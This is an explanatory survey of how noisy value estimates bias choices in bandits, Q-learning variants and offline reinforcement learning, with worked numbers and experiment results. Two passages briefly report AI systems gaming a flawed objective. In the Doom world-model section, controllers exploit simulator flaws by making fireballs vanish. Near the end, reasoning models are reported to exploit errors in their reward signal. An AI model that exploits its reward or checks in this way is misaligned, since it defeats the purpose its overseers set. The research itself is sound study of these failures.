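Trying an option just to learn about it can make sense when choices repeat, but not when there is only one choice. Suppose a known option pays 10 a round, and an unknown one pays either 0 every round or 15 every round, with equal chance. One trial reveals which. The unknown option is worth 7.5 a round on average, so someone with one round left should take the known option.

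With n rounds left, always taking the known option yields 10n. Trying the unknown option yields 7.5 on average in the first round. After that, the chooser keeps it if it gave 15 and otherwise returns to the known option, which averages 12.5 a round. The expected total is 7.5 + 12.5(n − 1), which exceeds 10n only when n > 2. With ten rounds left, trying the unknown option yields 120 on average, compared with 100 for always taking the known one.

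The trial is worthwhile because its result can change later choices. If the unknown option paid 5 or 10, its average would still be 7.5, but it could never beat the known option, so trying it would be a waste however many rounds remained. Trying it would also be a waste if a new coin toss decided between 0 and 15 in every round, because the first result would not help predict later ones.

Most real trials are less conclusive, so a chooser has to decide how many to make. Upper-confidence-bound rules rank each option by the highest value it could plausibly have. One common version, for payoffs between 0 and 1, adds a bonus to an option's average payoff so far:

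average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the chooser has tried the option. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds, one option has averaged 0.6 over 900 trials and another has averaged 0.4 over 100. The bonuses are about 0.12 and 0.37, so the totals are 0.72 and 0.77. The chooser tries the second option next even though it has the lower average.

An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value. It deliberately favours the options people understand least, which a correction for the optimizer's curse tries to prevent. The rule works because the chooser will see the result. If an option ranked high by mistake, further trials lower its average and shrink its bonus. The rule makes little sense for a single choice, or where one bad trial would be a disaster.

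Checking a shortlist before making a final choice has a similar advantage, because candidates with noisy estimates may turn out to be much better than expected, and the chooser can drop those who turn out worse. Emelianov and colleagues also model a chooser who draws up a shortlist from noisy estimates, learns the true quality of everyone on it, and then takes the best. In one example, a tenth of all candidates get through both stages. When the shortlist is barely longer than that, drawing it up from raw estimates does much worse than taking equal shares from both groups. When it includes between 20 and 50 percent of candidates, using raw estimates does slightly better, though never by more than 2 percent.

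Learning from experience can also make people underrate an option. Suppose a new option pays 0 or 20 with equal chance each round, for an average of 10, and a familiar one always pays 8. Many people try the new option once. Half of them get 0 and never try it again. The other half get 20, keep choosing it and eventually learn that it pays about 10. The first group believes it is worth 0 and the second believes it is worth 10, so the average belief is 5, half the true value. The first results were unbiased, since 0 and 20 average 10. The bias appears because only the people who got 20 keep trying the option and correct their first estimate.

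This is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The effect is strongest for options with variable results, because they produce more bad first impressions. An upper-confidence-bound rule limits the effect because the bonus for a neglected option grows slowly until the chooser tries it again.

Options that start slowly are at a similar disadvantage. Denrell and colleagues describe a 2001 simulation by Denrell and March in which some firms had a technology with a fixed payoff and others had one that yielded little at first but improved with use. The improving technology was better in the long run, but firms that used it were likely to fail before they benefited, and it became less common over time.

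In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) analyse an organisation that wants to identify the abler of two people from rough measures of their performance. They show that even the best selection process favours whoever does well early, including when luck matters much more than the difference in ability. A promising option can therefore lose out because of early bad luck, even when the chooser does everything right.

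## Computer experiments: overestimated actions in Q-learning

Many computer experiments with known true values come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of the most popular methods choose actions using noisy value estimates and also learn from the highest of those estimates, so an overestimate can affect both what the agent does and what it learns.

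### The Q-learning update

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to another state. In a maze, the state is the agent's position and the actions are steps in different directions. The value of an action has to include later rewards, because a step that brings no immediate reward may lead to the exit.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The estimate represents the total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates the estimate:

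Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the step size α determines how far the old estimate moves towards it. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1 and the highest estimate in the new state is 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 10 and the new estimate is 4.6.

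The agent doesn't wait to see how the rest of the episode goes. It uses its own highest estimate in place of the future rewards, and that number is too high on average. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for any particular action, so its average must be at least as high as the average for any particular action:

E[max Q(s′, a′)] ≥ max E[Q(s′, a′)]

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action. This is a little stronger than the optimizer's curse, because the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value of the best action, not just that of the action chosen. Researchers call this overestimation "maximization bias."

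Thrun and Schwartz described the problem in 1993 using a simple model, which *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) later extended. In the model, all M actions in the new state have the same true value, and each estimate has an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −τ and τ. The target is then too high by an average of γτ(M − 1)/(M + 1). With τ = 1 and γ = 0.95, the average excess is 0.32 for two actions, 0.78 for ten and 0.93 for a hundred.

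The excess becomes part of Q(s, a), which enters the target for any action that leads to s. Suppose the estimates in the new state are already too high by B on average, and taking the highest adds another c. The target is then too high by γ(B + c). If the agent keeps returning to states like this one, the error settles where B = γ(B + c), or B = γc/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the settled error is 19 times c, and with 0.99 it is 99 times c.

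### A branch with many noisy actions

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use a small example to show how this changes an agent's behaviour. The agent starts in state A. If it goes right, the episode ends with a reward of zero. If it goes left, it earns nothing and reaches state B, where many actions are available. Each ends the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is always a mistake because it loses 0.1 on average.

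Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each once. The ten estimates average −0.1, but the highest averages 1.44. Q-learning uses the highest estimate to value the move that led to B, so the estimate for going left rises well above zero.

The estimate for going left from A is too high on average because it comes from the highest of the ten estimates at B, the next state. The noise at B therefore distorts the agent's choice at A. Symmetric errors alone would give the noisy option no advantage there, because the agent compares only two options.

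The agent overestimates the value of going left and chooses that move too often. It acts at random 10 percent of the time, so if it knew the true values, it would go left only when exploring, in 5 percent of episodes. Instead, Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right, and each of those trips loses an average of 0.1 in reward.

More data reduces the overestimate in this case. If the agent averages n rewards for each action at B, the errors have a spread of 1/√n, and the highest estimate averages −0.1 + 1.54/√n. This average falls below zero after about 237 rewards per action. The actual agent's highest estimate falls below zero sooner, because the agent keeps trying the action that looks best and lowers its estimate when the rewards fall short of it.

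The improvement stops early if the step size is fixed. With α = 0.1, recent rewards count so heavily that the estimates stay about as noisy as averages of 19 rewards, however long training lasts. Sutton and Barto's agent used this step size, and even after long training it went left in about 10 percent of episodes instead of 5 percent.

### Separate estimates for choosing and valuing

Q-learning uses the same estimates to pick the best action in the new state and to say what that action is worth. A lucky reward can therefore make an action both the winner and overvalued. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and learning them from separate experiences. One set picks the action and the other values it:

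a* = the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a′)

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α[r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

At each step, the agent picks which set to update at random, as with a coin toss. When it updates Q_B, the two sets swap roles. The agent can still use both sets to choose actions, for instance by averaging them.

The double estimator, as van Hasselt called this method, is much like splitting the data from an A/B test. He knew of no earlier discussion of it, but *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Stone in 1974.

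The double estimator avoids overestimation because the chance errors that made an action rank highest in Q_A don't affect Q_B. If both sets of estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, Q_B's estimate for the chosen action equals that action's true value on average. That value can't exceed the best action's true value, so the double estimate can't exceed it on average either.

The average double estimate can be below the true maximum, though. Van Hasselt's proof has two cases. If the action with the highest value in Q_A is truly a best action, its value in Q_B is right on average. If it is a worse action, the average value in Q_B is that action's true value, which is below the maximum. The overall average is therefore too low whenever a worse action might be chosen. If all the actions are equally good, this cannot happen, and the double estimate is unbiased.

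Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and their estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate averages 1.20, so the usual method overstates the best value by 0.20. The better action has the higher estimate 76 percent of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76, which is too low by 0.24, a slightly larger bias than the one it corrects.

In Sutton and Barto's example, all the actions at B are equally good, so the double estimate for going left is correct on average, but noise will sometimes push it above zero. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reran the example and found that Double Q-learning still went left slightly more than 5 percent of the time. The paper was promoting a rival method, but noisy estimates can be expected to leave some error.

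### Roulette and a small grid

Van Hasselt tested both algorithms on roulette. The player can make any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and walking away is worth zero. After a bet, the player has the same choices again. The program updated its estimates for all 171 actions in every trial, with a discount factor of 0.95.

With a step size of 1/n for the nth update, Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 trials. With a step size of 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly, the estimates were between $9.58 and $9.64. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and did not underestimate them significantly.

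By then, the luck of individual spins explained very little of the error. A $1 bet on a single number pays $36 about once in 38 spins. The standard deviation of its payout is about $5.76, so the average of 100,000 payouts has a standard error of only about 2 cents. The large overestimates are probably left over from early trials, when a few wins made some bets look extremely valuable. Every bet leads back to the same table, so every bet's estimate includes the highest estimate there, and all the estimates end up wrong by nearly the same amount.

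The step size affects how quickly this leftover error fades. With a step size of 1/n, each estimate is a plain average of all its past targets, including the early inflated ones. The update formula implies that, once new noise is negligible, the number of trials must grow about a million-fold to halve the error. With 1/n^0.8, the error would halve between trial 100,000 and about trial 340,000. Under standard conditions, both algorithms are guaranteed to reach the correct values eventually, but this can take a very long time.

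An agent that acted on the Q-learning estimates would always bet instead of walking away, and would lose about 5 cents a spin. The estimates favor betting because there are many bets and their payouts are noisy. The program had tried each bet as often as walking away, so the experiment shows the effect of noise without any difference in familiarity.

In van Hasselt's other experiment, the agent has to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal chance, or −1 on average, and the last action gives +5. The best route takes five actions, so with a discount factor γ of 0.95, the best action at the start has a true value of 5γ⁴ − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³), or about 0.36.

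Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, repeated this experiment and compared the learned values with the exact correct value, 0.36. Q-learning's highest estimate at the start was about 14.75, and Double Q-learning's was about −7.58.

Double Q-learning still earned much higher rewards in van Hasselt's experiment, even though its estimates were not much closer to the true values. To choose well, an agent needs to rank its actions correctly, and it can do that even when all its estimates are far too low. The size of the bias is therefore a poor guide to how much reward the agent loses.

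### Neural networks and Atari games

An Atari game has far too many possible screens to store a separate estimate for each one. DeepMind's 2015 program DQN instead used a neural network to predict action values from the screen. The network generalises from screens it has seen to similar ones, so an update for one situation can unpredictably change its estimates for others. Ren and colleagues point out that more data or a larger network won't remove all the resulting errors. Large overestimates appeared even in games with almost no randomness, so noisy rewards are not the only cause.

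Wagenbach and Sabatelli found large overestimates in CartPole, a task with non-random rewards in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a discount factor of 0.999, the correct value at the start is about 181, but DQN overestimated it by about 1,459 on average. Lowering the discount factor to 0.97 reduced the overestimate to about 3.5 without making the agent worse at the task. The correct value also fell, to about 34, but the error shrank far more. One would expect this if errors build up from state to state, because a lower discount factor passes less of each error back.

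DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces from time to time. It uses this copy both to pick the next action and to estimate its value. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and two colleagues introduced later in 2015, picks the action with the current network and estimates its value with the older copy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this cut overestimation by a factor of three to five across 49 Atari games and raised median performance by 20 percent.

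The two sets of estimates in Double DQN are far from independent, because one comes from a recent copy of the network that produces the other. If the current network overestimates an action's value, the older copy probably did too.

In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proposed a more cautious correction for tasks with continuous actions, such as the angle of a robot's joint. They trained two networks and used the lower of their two estimates in the target:

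r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

The lower of two independent normal estimates is, on average, 0.56 standard deviations below the true value. An action whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 is therefore underestimated by about 0.06 on average, and one with a standard deviation of 1 by 0.56. This pessimism penalises poorly understood actions the most. In practice the penalty will be smaller, because both networks learn from the same data and share some of their errors.

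Lan and colleagues turned this idea into an adjustable correction. Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and uses the highest of these in the target. With N = 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. As N grows, the bias falls and eventually becomes negative. In their model with eight equally good actions, errors of up to 1 in either direction and no discounting, the average bias is +0.78 with one estimate per action, +0.40 with two, +0.13 with three, −0.06 with four and −0.44 with eight. These figures assume that the errors stay the same size as N grows, although sharing the data among more estimates would make each one noisier.

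*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) presents the first full adaptation of van Hasselt's original algorithm to deep learning. The program trains two sets of estimates, and each set learns from the other's values. The two sets share most of one network but have separate output layers, and each update uses a different sample of the agent's experience for each set.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared the new program with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, training each program five times per game. They measured overestimation by comparing the agent's predictions with the rewards it went on to collect, because nobody can calculate the true values exactly for games this complicated. Double DQN overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*. The new program reduced overestimation in 42 games and performed better in 47. Its average score relative to human play, taken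 over the middle half of results, was 31 percent higher.

The new program's smaller bias doesn't seem to come from making half as many updates as Double DQN. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled its updates on a set of 11 games, it still overestimated less than Double DQN. Halving Double DQN's updates didn't improve its performance.

They also tried making the two sets of estimates more independent. With two separate networks, overestimation fell so far that the program often underestimated, and its advantage over Double DQN shrank from 31 to 23 percent. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and made performance much worse. Less sharing makes the errors more independent, but it also gives each network less to learn from. The results from the games therefore show that the bias is common and that independent estimates reduce it, but not how much of the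 better play comes from removing the bias.

### When underestimation does more harm

Lan and colleagues designed a test in which they could control whether overestimation helped. They used a version of Sutton and Barto's example with eight actions at B. In one setting, the noisy rewards averaged −0.1, so the agent should go right. In the other, they averaged +0.1, so it should go left.

When the noisy branch was worse, every method eventually learned to avoid it. Double Q-learning did so fastest, followed by the versions of Maxmin Q-learning with the most estimates. When the noisy branch was better, Q-learning found the right answer fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on the wrong one. The averages over 5,000 runs leave little doubt that overestimation and underestimation can each help or hurt in this setting. Overestimation draws the agent towards noisy regions, which is useful if those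 regions are good.

This is a valid objection to treating the bias as a defect in every case. But Q-learning succeeded in the second version only because the experimenters had put the better rewards where the noise was. An agent that has no reason to expect this arrangement can't count on its errors to lead it to better rewards.

Noise can also be harmful even when it carries no information about where the good rewards are. In Mountain Car, an agent has to drive a car up a hill in as few steps as possible. Lan and colleagues added random noise to the reward for every step. With little noise, all the methods performed about equally well. When the reward averaged −1 with a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning failed to reach the top within 5,000 steps. Double Q-learning sometimes took more than 400 steps even after many episodes, while Maxmin Q-learning was much more stable.

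In blackjack, Wagenbach and Sabatelli found that Double Q-learning underestimated the value of play and earned less than Q-learning with an adjusted step size. It tended to stand when it should have drawn another card, probably because standing ends the player's turn, so its value comes directly from the result, while the value of drawing often depends on the underestimated value of a later decision. This is the reverse of Sutton and Barto's example, in which the agent too often chooses the move that leads to further choices.

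Ren and colleagues show that underestimation can also sustain itself. In their example, an agent can stay in one state and earn 1.1 per step, or move to another and earn 1 per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying for good is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. Each estimate has a random error of up to 1 in either direction, which is small compared with the difference of 10.

Yet the model has an equilibrium in which Double Q-learning values the first state at about 100.16. At that value, staying appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or about 100.26, which is only 0.26 more than moving. With a gap this small, the errors make moving look better about 38 percent of the time. Averaging over the right and wrong choices gives 100.16 again, so the estimate does not tend to rise. The correct value of 110 is also an equilibrium, and which one the agent reaches depends on where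 it starts. This model assumes that the errors never shrink, so it fits neural networks better than it fits a table of averages. Whether ordinary Q-learning can get stuck in a similar way is an open question.

Neither overestimation nor underestimation is always better, so some recent work aims to make the bias easier to adjust. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which one set of estimates shortlists K actions and the other picks the best of them and supplies its value. This method is the same as Double Q-learning when K is one, and it overestimates much as Q-learning does when the shortlist includes every action. In a version of the Atari game *Asterix*, Li and colleagues report average rewards at least 53 percent higher than those of competing methods, though this was their headline result and may not be typical.

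They also tested how the bias changes with the number of actions, using between 20 and 80 actions that all had an average reward of zero. After 10,000 steps, Q-learning's highest estimate was above zero and Double Q-learning's was below it. Both errors grew with the number of actions. Van Hasselt's proof doesn't predict Double Q-learning's underestimate, because the double estimator is unbiased when all actions are equally good. One possible explanation is that the agent stops trying actions after early bad luck, as in the hot stove effect, which biases its estimates of individual actions.

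Van Hasselt argues that maximization bias differs from the optimism that exploration rules add on purpose, which fades with experience. In the roulette experiment, the bias was still large after 100,000 trials of each bet. An agent that needs optimism to explore can use Double Q-learning and start with high estimates, which fall as results come in.

Exploration can also correct some of the overestimation. Van Hasselt's agent in the grid tried the actions it overrated more often than the others, which tended to bring their estimates down. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records can't correct its estimates this way, because it never tries the actions it overrates.

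## Computer experiments: options outside a value model's training data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try anything out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a way to turn large datasets into decision-making programs, with possible uses in healthcare, education and robotics. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but can't let a program experiment on patients. The records show what doctors did and what happened next, but not what would have happened if they had done something else.

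### Why the errors persist

An offline agent usually scores actions with a value model, a function learned from the record. If an action appears often in the record, its score reflects actual results. An action unlike anything in the record is called an out-of-distribution option. A neural network will still give it a score, but that score is a guess based on other actions.

Suppose 100 actions are available in some state, but the training data contains only two of them, worth 5 and 6, and the model has learned both values accurately. The other 98 are all worth 4, and the model's estimates of them are right on average, with an error spread of 2. The highest of those 98 estimates will average about 9. The agent will almost certainly choose one of these 98 actions, expecting about 9 and getting 4, even though an action worth 6 was available.

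An offline agent never tries the action, so it keeps the estimate of 9, which then inflates its estimates for earlier states. Going over the record again adds no evidence, and a longer record doesn't help if it contains only the same two actions.

Unlike the bets in van Hasselt's roulette experiment, an unrecorded action has no results to average. Double Q-learning helps only if its two sets of estimates contain different guesses about the action's value.

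### Learning from another agent's experience

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error. They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a method related to Q-learning that handles continuous actions. DDPG trains one network to estimate the values of actions and another to output the action with the highest estimate. In each test, one agent acted in the simulation, and another learned from the record of what happened without acting itself.

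The tests differed in what the record contained. In one, the acting agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random variation in its actions, so the record covered many kinds of behaviour. In another, the record was a million steps of behaviour from an acting agent that was already an expert. In the third, both agents learned at the same time from the same growing record.

The offline agent did much worse than the acting agent in all three tests. Even when both learned from the same record with the same algorithm, the gap appeared in every trial. The acting agent tended to try the actions it overrated, and the disappointing results went into the record, but nobody tested the actions that the offline agent overrated.

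When trained on the expert's record, the offline agent could have done well by copying the expert. But it soon began taking actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. This test supports the overestimation, over-selection and loss claims, because the agent overestimated unfamiliar actions, chose them too often, and did worse than it could have done with familiar ones.

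Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy called BCQ, which restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the record. An additional network generates candidate actions, the program adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. This amounts to copying the record when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited.

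BCQ matched or beat the agent that produced the record in all three tests. It also did much better than an imperfect expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and added noise to its other actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the method does at least as well as whoever produced the record when the world has no randomness and is small enough for a table of values, but this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy (a rule for choosing actions), existing offline algorithms failed to outperform that policy.

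### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose any action but train the value model to give low scores to actions that the record doesn't support. The main version of their method, known as CQL, minimises this quantity:

α × [average of log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

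The squared term is ordinary Q-learning, which keeps the estimates for recorded actions close to their targets. The expression log Σ exp Q(s, a) is a "soft maximum" over all the actions in a state, and usually lies just above the highest estimate. Minimising it pushes down high estimates, whether or not their actions appear in the record. The subtracted average pushes the estimates for recorded actions back up. α sets the strength of both pushes relative to ordinary learning.

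Suppose three actions have estimates of 1, 1 and 5. The soft maximum is about 5.04, and about 96 percent of the downward push falls on the action with an estimate of 5. If that action never appears in the record, nothing pushes its estimate back up, so the estimate falls. If people always took that action in that state, the upward push nearly cancels the downward one.

A simpler version with a table of values shows how the penalty depends on the data. Each update sets an action's estimate to

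target − α(μ/β − 1)

where μ is how often the agent would take the action and β is how often it appears in the record for that state. With α = 1, an action that the agent would take 90 percent of the time but that makes up 10 percent of the record loses 8 points. An action with equal frequencies loses nothing. Like shrinkage, this correction is larger when there is less evidence. But it depends on how rare the action is, not on how large the error actually is, so it also penalises rare actions that the model has valued correctly.

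Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of data recorded from simulated robots. The table shows results for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The standard algorithm is SAC, which was designed for agents that can act during training.

| Source of the record | Standard algorithm | Copying the record | CQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
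| Random behaviour | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Moderately good behaviour | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Expert behaviour | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Random and expert mixed | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |

The standard algorithm learned more from a robot moving at random than from an expert. A likely reason is that random behaviour covers many actions, including bad ones, while an expert's record contains no evidence that other actions are worse. The same was true of the two other robots tested, though the gaps were much smaller. CQL did well with both kinds of record, but it did no better than copying the recorded actions when the record came entirely from an expert.

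### A game inside a learned simulator

Some agents learn a world model, a simulator that predicts how the world will respond to their actions, and then train or plan inside it. A plan's estimated value is the reward the simulator predicts for it. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) tested this approach on a version of the video game *Doom* in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

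They recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each screen into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then searched for a controller, a small program with 1,088 adjustable numbers, that survived as long as possible in the simulator. The controller never played the real game during training.

In early experiments, the search found controllers whose movements stopped the simulated monsters from shooting during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. This doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that policies like this usually fail because they lead to situations unlike the training data, where the simulator is wrong.

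They could make the simulator more random by raising a setting called temperature. They trained a controller in the simulator at each of five temperatures, then averaged each controller's score over 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

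Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse than random. Of the five controllers, the one with the highest simulated score had the lowest real score.

Not all of this gap comes from searching for flaws. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have scored well there, so the first row mainly shows that the simulator was too easy. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of selection, because only particular movements made them vanish.

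Raising the temperature made the simulator harder to play and its flaws harder to exploit reliably. At 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the simulator. At 1.30, the simulator seems to have been too hard to learn from, and the score in the real game fell. Finding the best temperature required testing in the real game, which an offline agent couldn't do.

### Subtracting disagreement

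Another approach is to train several simulators on the same record and see where their predictions differ. They usually agree about familiar actions, because the same data constrains all of them. For unfamiliar actions, each simulator fills in the gap differently, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of the error spread. A planner can then subtract a multiple of it:

penalised value = average prediction − λ × standard deviation of the predictions

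This is a form of pessimism, which ranks options by a cautious lower estimate instead of the central one. Suppose five simulators predict the total reward of two plans.

| Plan | Five predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Penalised value, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.63 | 9.37 |
| Unfamiliar | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 12 | 5.66 | 6.34 |

The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, but the familiar plan wins after the penalty. The ranking flips when λ exceeds about 0.4.

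If these were the only two plans and the five simulators were equally likely to be right, the unfamiliar plan would be worth 12 on average, and the penalty would lead to the worse choice. The argument for a penalty is stronger when a planner has searched thousands of unfamiliar plans, because most of the simulators probably happened to overrate the plan with the highest average prediction.

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) subtract a penalty of this kind from the reward at every simulated step. They prove that if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error, the penalised total never exceeds the plan's true value. The agent can still take unfamiliar actions, but only if the predicted gain outweighs the penalty. Yu and colleagues wanted to allow this because the recorded behaviour may be poor or come from a different task.

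The guarantee can require a very large penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a state's value can be as high as 100. If a simulator predicts the wrong next state 1 percent of the time, its estimate of a step's value could be off by up to 1, the largest possible reward. In practice, researchers estimate the simulator's error by rougher methods and tune λ, so the proof no longer applies.

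MOPO measures error by the spread of next states its simulators predict, rather than by their disagreement. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, each simulator predicts its own spread, and the penalty is based on the largest one. This measure can confuse outcome risk with ignorance. A familiar action with random results, like a coin toss, would have a wide predicted spread even if the simulator had the odds exactly right. Disagreement between average predictions avoids this problem, because simulators trained on enough coin tosses will agree on the average.

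### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose all five simulators above also predicted about 30 for a third plan that was really worth 5. The penalty would be tiny, and the plan would easily score highest. Models with the same design, trained on the same record, are likely to share some errors, and a planner that searches long enough may find those errors.

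Kumar and colleagues trained several value networks on the same data and took the lowest estimate, a common safeguard against overestimation. This failed severely on one Hopper dataset, where the lowest of two estimates was about 26 trillion too high and the lowest of 20 was still 885,000 too high. CQL's estimate was about 7 too low. The value networks learned from their own estimates, so their errors could compound. Yu and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates work better for simulators, which learn from recorded outcomes.

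Recent planners often use a world model to predict compressed versions of camera images, then search for the actions that seem to lead closest to a goal. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that this search concentrates on action sequences that the model's error makes look better than they are, and that such a plan can lie within the training distribution, since the error only has to be rare in the data.

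A world model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work for planning. According to *Skill-JEPA* (2026), accuracy on the training data does not predict planning success, but accuracy on the states that the planner reaches does. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), prediction error correlated poorly with whether a plan succeeded, based on 256 runs at each of four levels of change from the training conditions. Success fell sharply after even mild changes to the surroundings. The two papers differ on how closely prediction accuracy is related to planning success, but both count against judging a planner by how well its model predicts familiar data.

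Several recent methods restrict the search or bring back some feedback instead of relying on a penalty. *Back on Track* (2026) considers only actions close to those of an existing policy, which reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of model errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) collects the plans the search produces, corrects the model's predictions for them, and trains the model on the corrected predictions.

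Where real trials can't be run, people may still be able to spot impossible predictions. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) ask people to compare simulated sequences and train the model to favour the more realistic ones. This took a very large number of comparisons until the researchers focused on the regions where the model was most uncertain. That focus makes the method practical, but it could miss errors in predictions the model is confident about.

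It is less clear how well penalties work with large models. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used an uncertainty penalty to train policies for real robots, so the method can work beyond toy problems. But training several copies of a large model takes a lot of computation, and partly for this reason, *Reinforcement Learning* uses a different measure of uncertainty for diffusion models, a type of image and video generator. Training cautiously on fixed data may also cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively in this way were more likely to exploit errors in their reward signal once they began learning by trial and error.

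### What caution costs

A pessimistic agent can miss a good option because nobody has tried it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The training data contains many plays of one machine, which pays 1 half the time, and none of the other. The trained models' predictions differed from one another about ten times as much for the untried machine as for the familiar one. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent chose the familiar machine in all 100 rounds, however good the other one was.

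An agent without a penalty could learn during those 100 rounds by trying the unfamiliar machine ten times and then staying with the better machine. If the unfamiliar machine pays 90 percent of the time, the agent earns about 90 instead of 50. If it pays 10 percent of the time, the agent earns about 46, only 4 less than it would have earned without the trials.

Ni and colleagues built a full offline algorithm, NEUBAY, on the same principle. It trains 100 simulators, and the agent is trained in one at a time. Because the simulators differ, the agent learns to identify which kind of world it is in and adapt. The researchers also tested adding a disagreement penalty. The table gives average scores, with higher penalties to the right.

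| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking and running, D4RL data | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, narrower data | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Crossing a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average across the D4RL walking and running tasks, small penalties made little difference and large ones lowered scores. But Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which probably favoured that version. The effect also varied widely between datasets. On one moderately good Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

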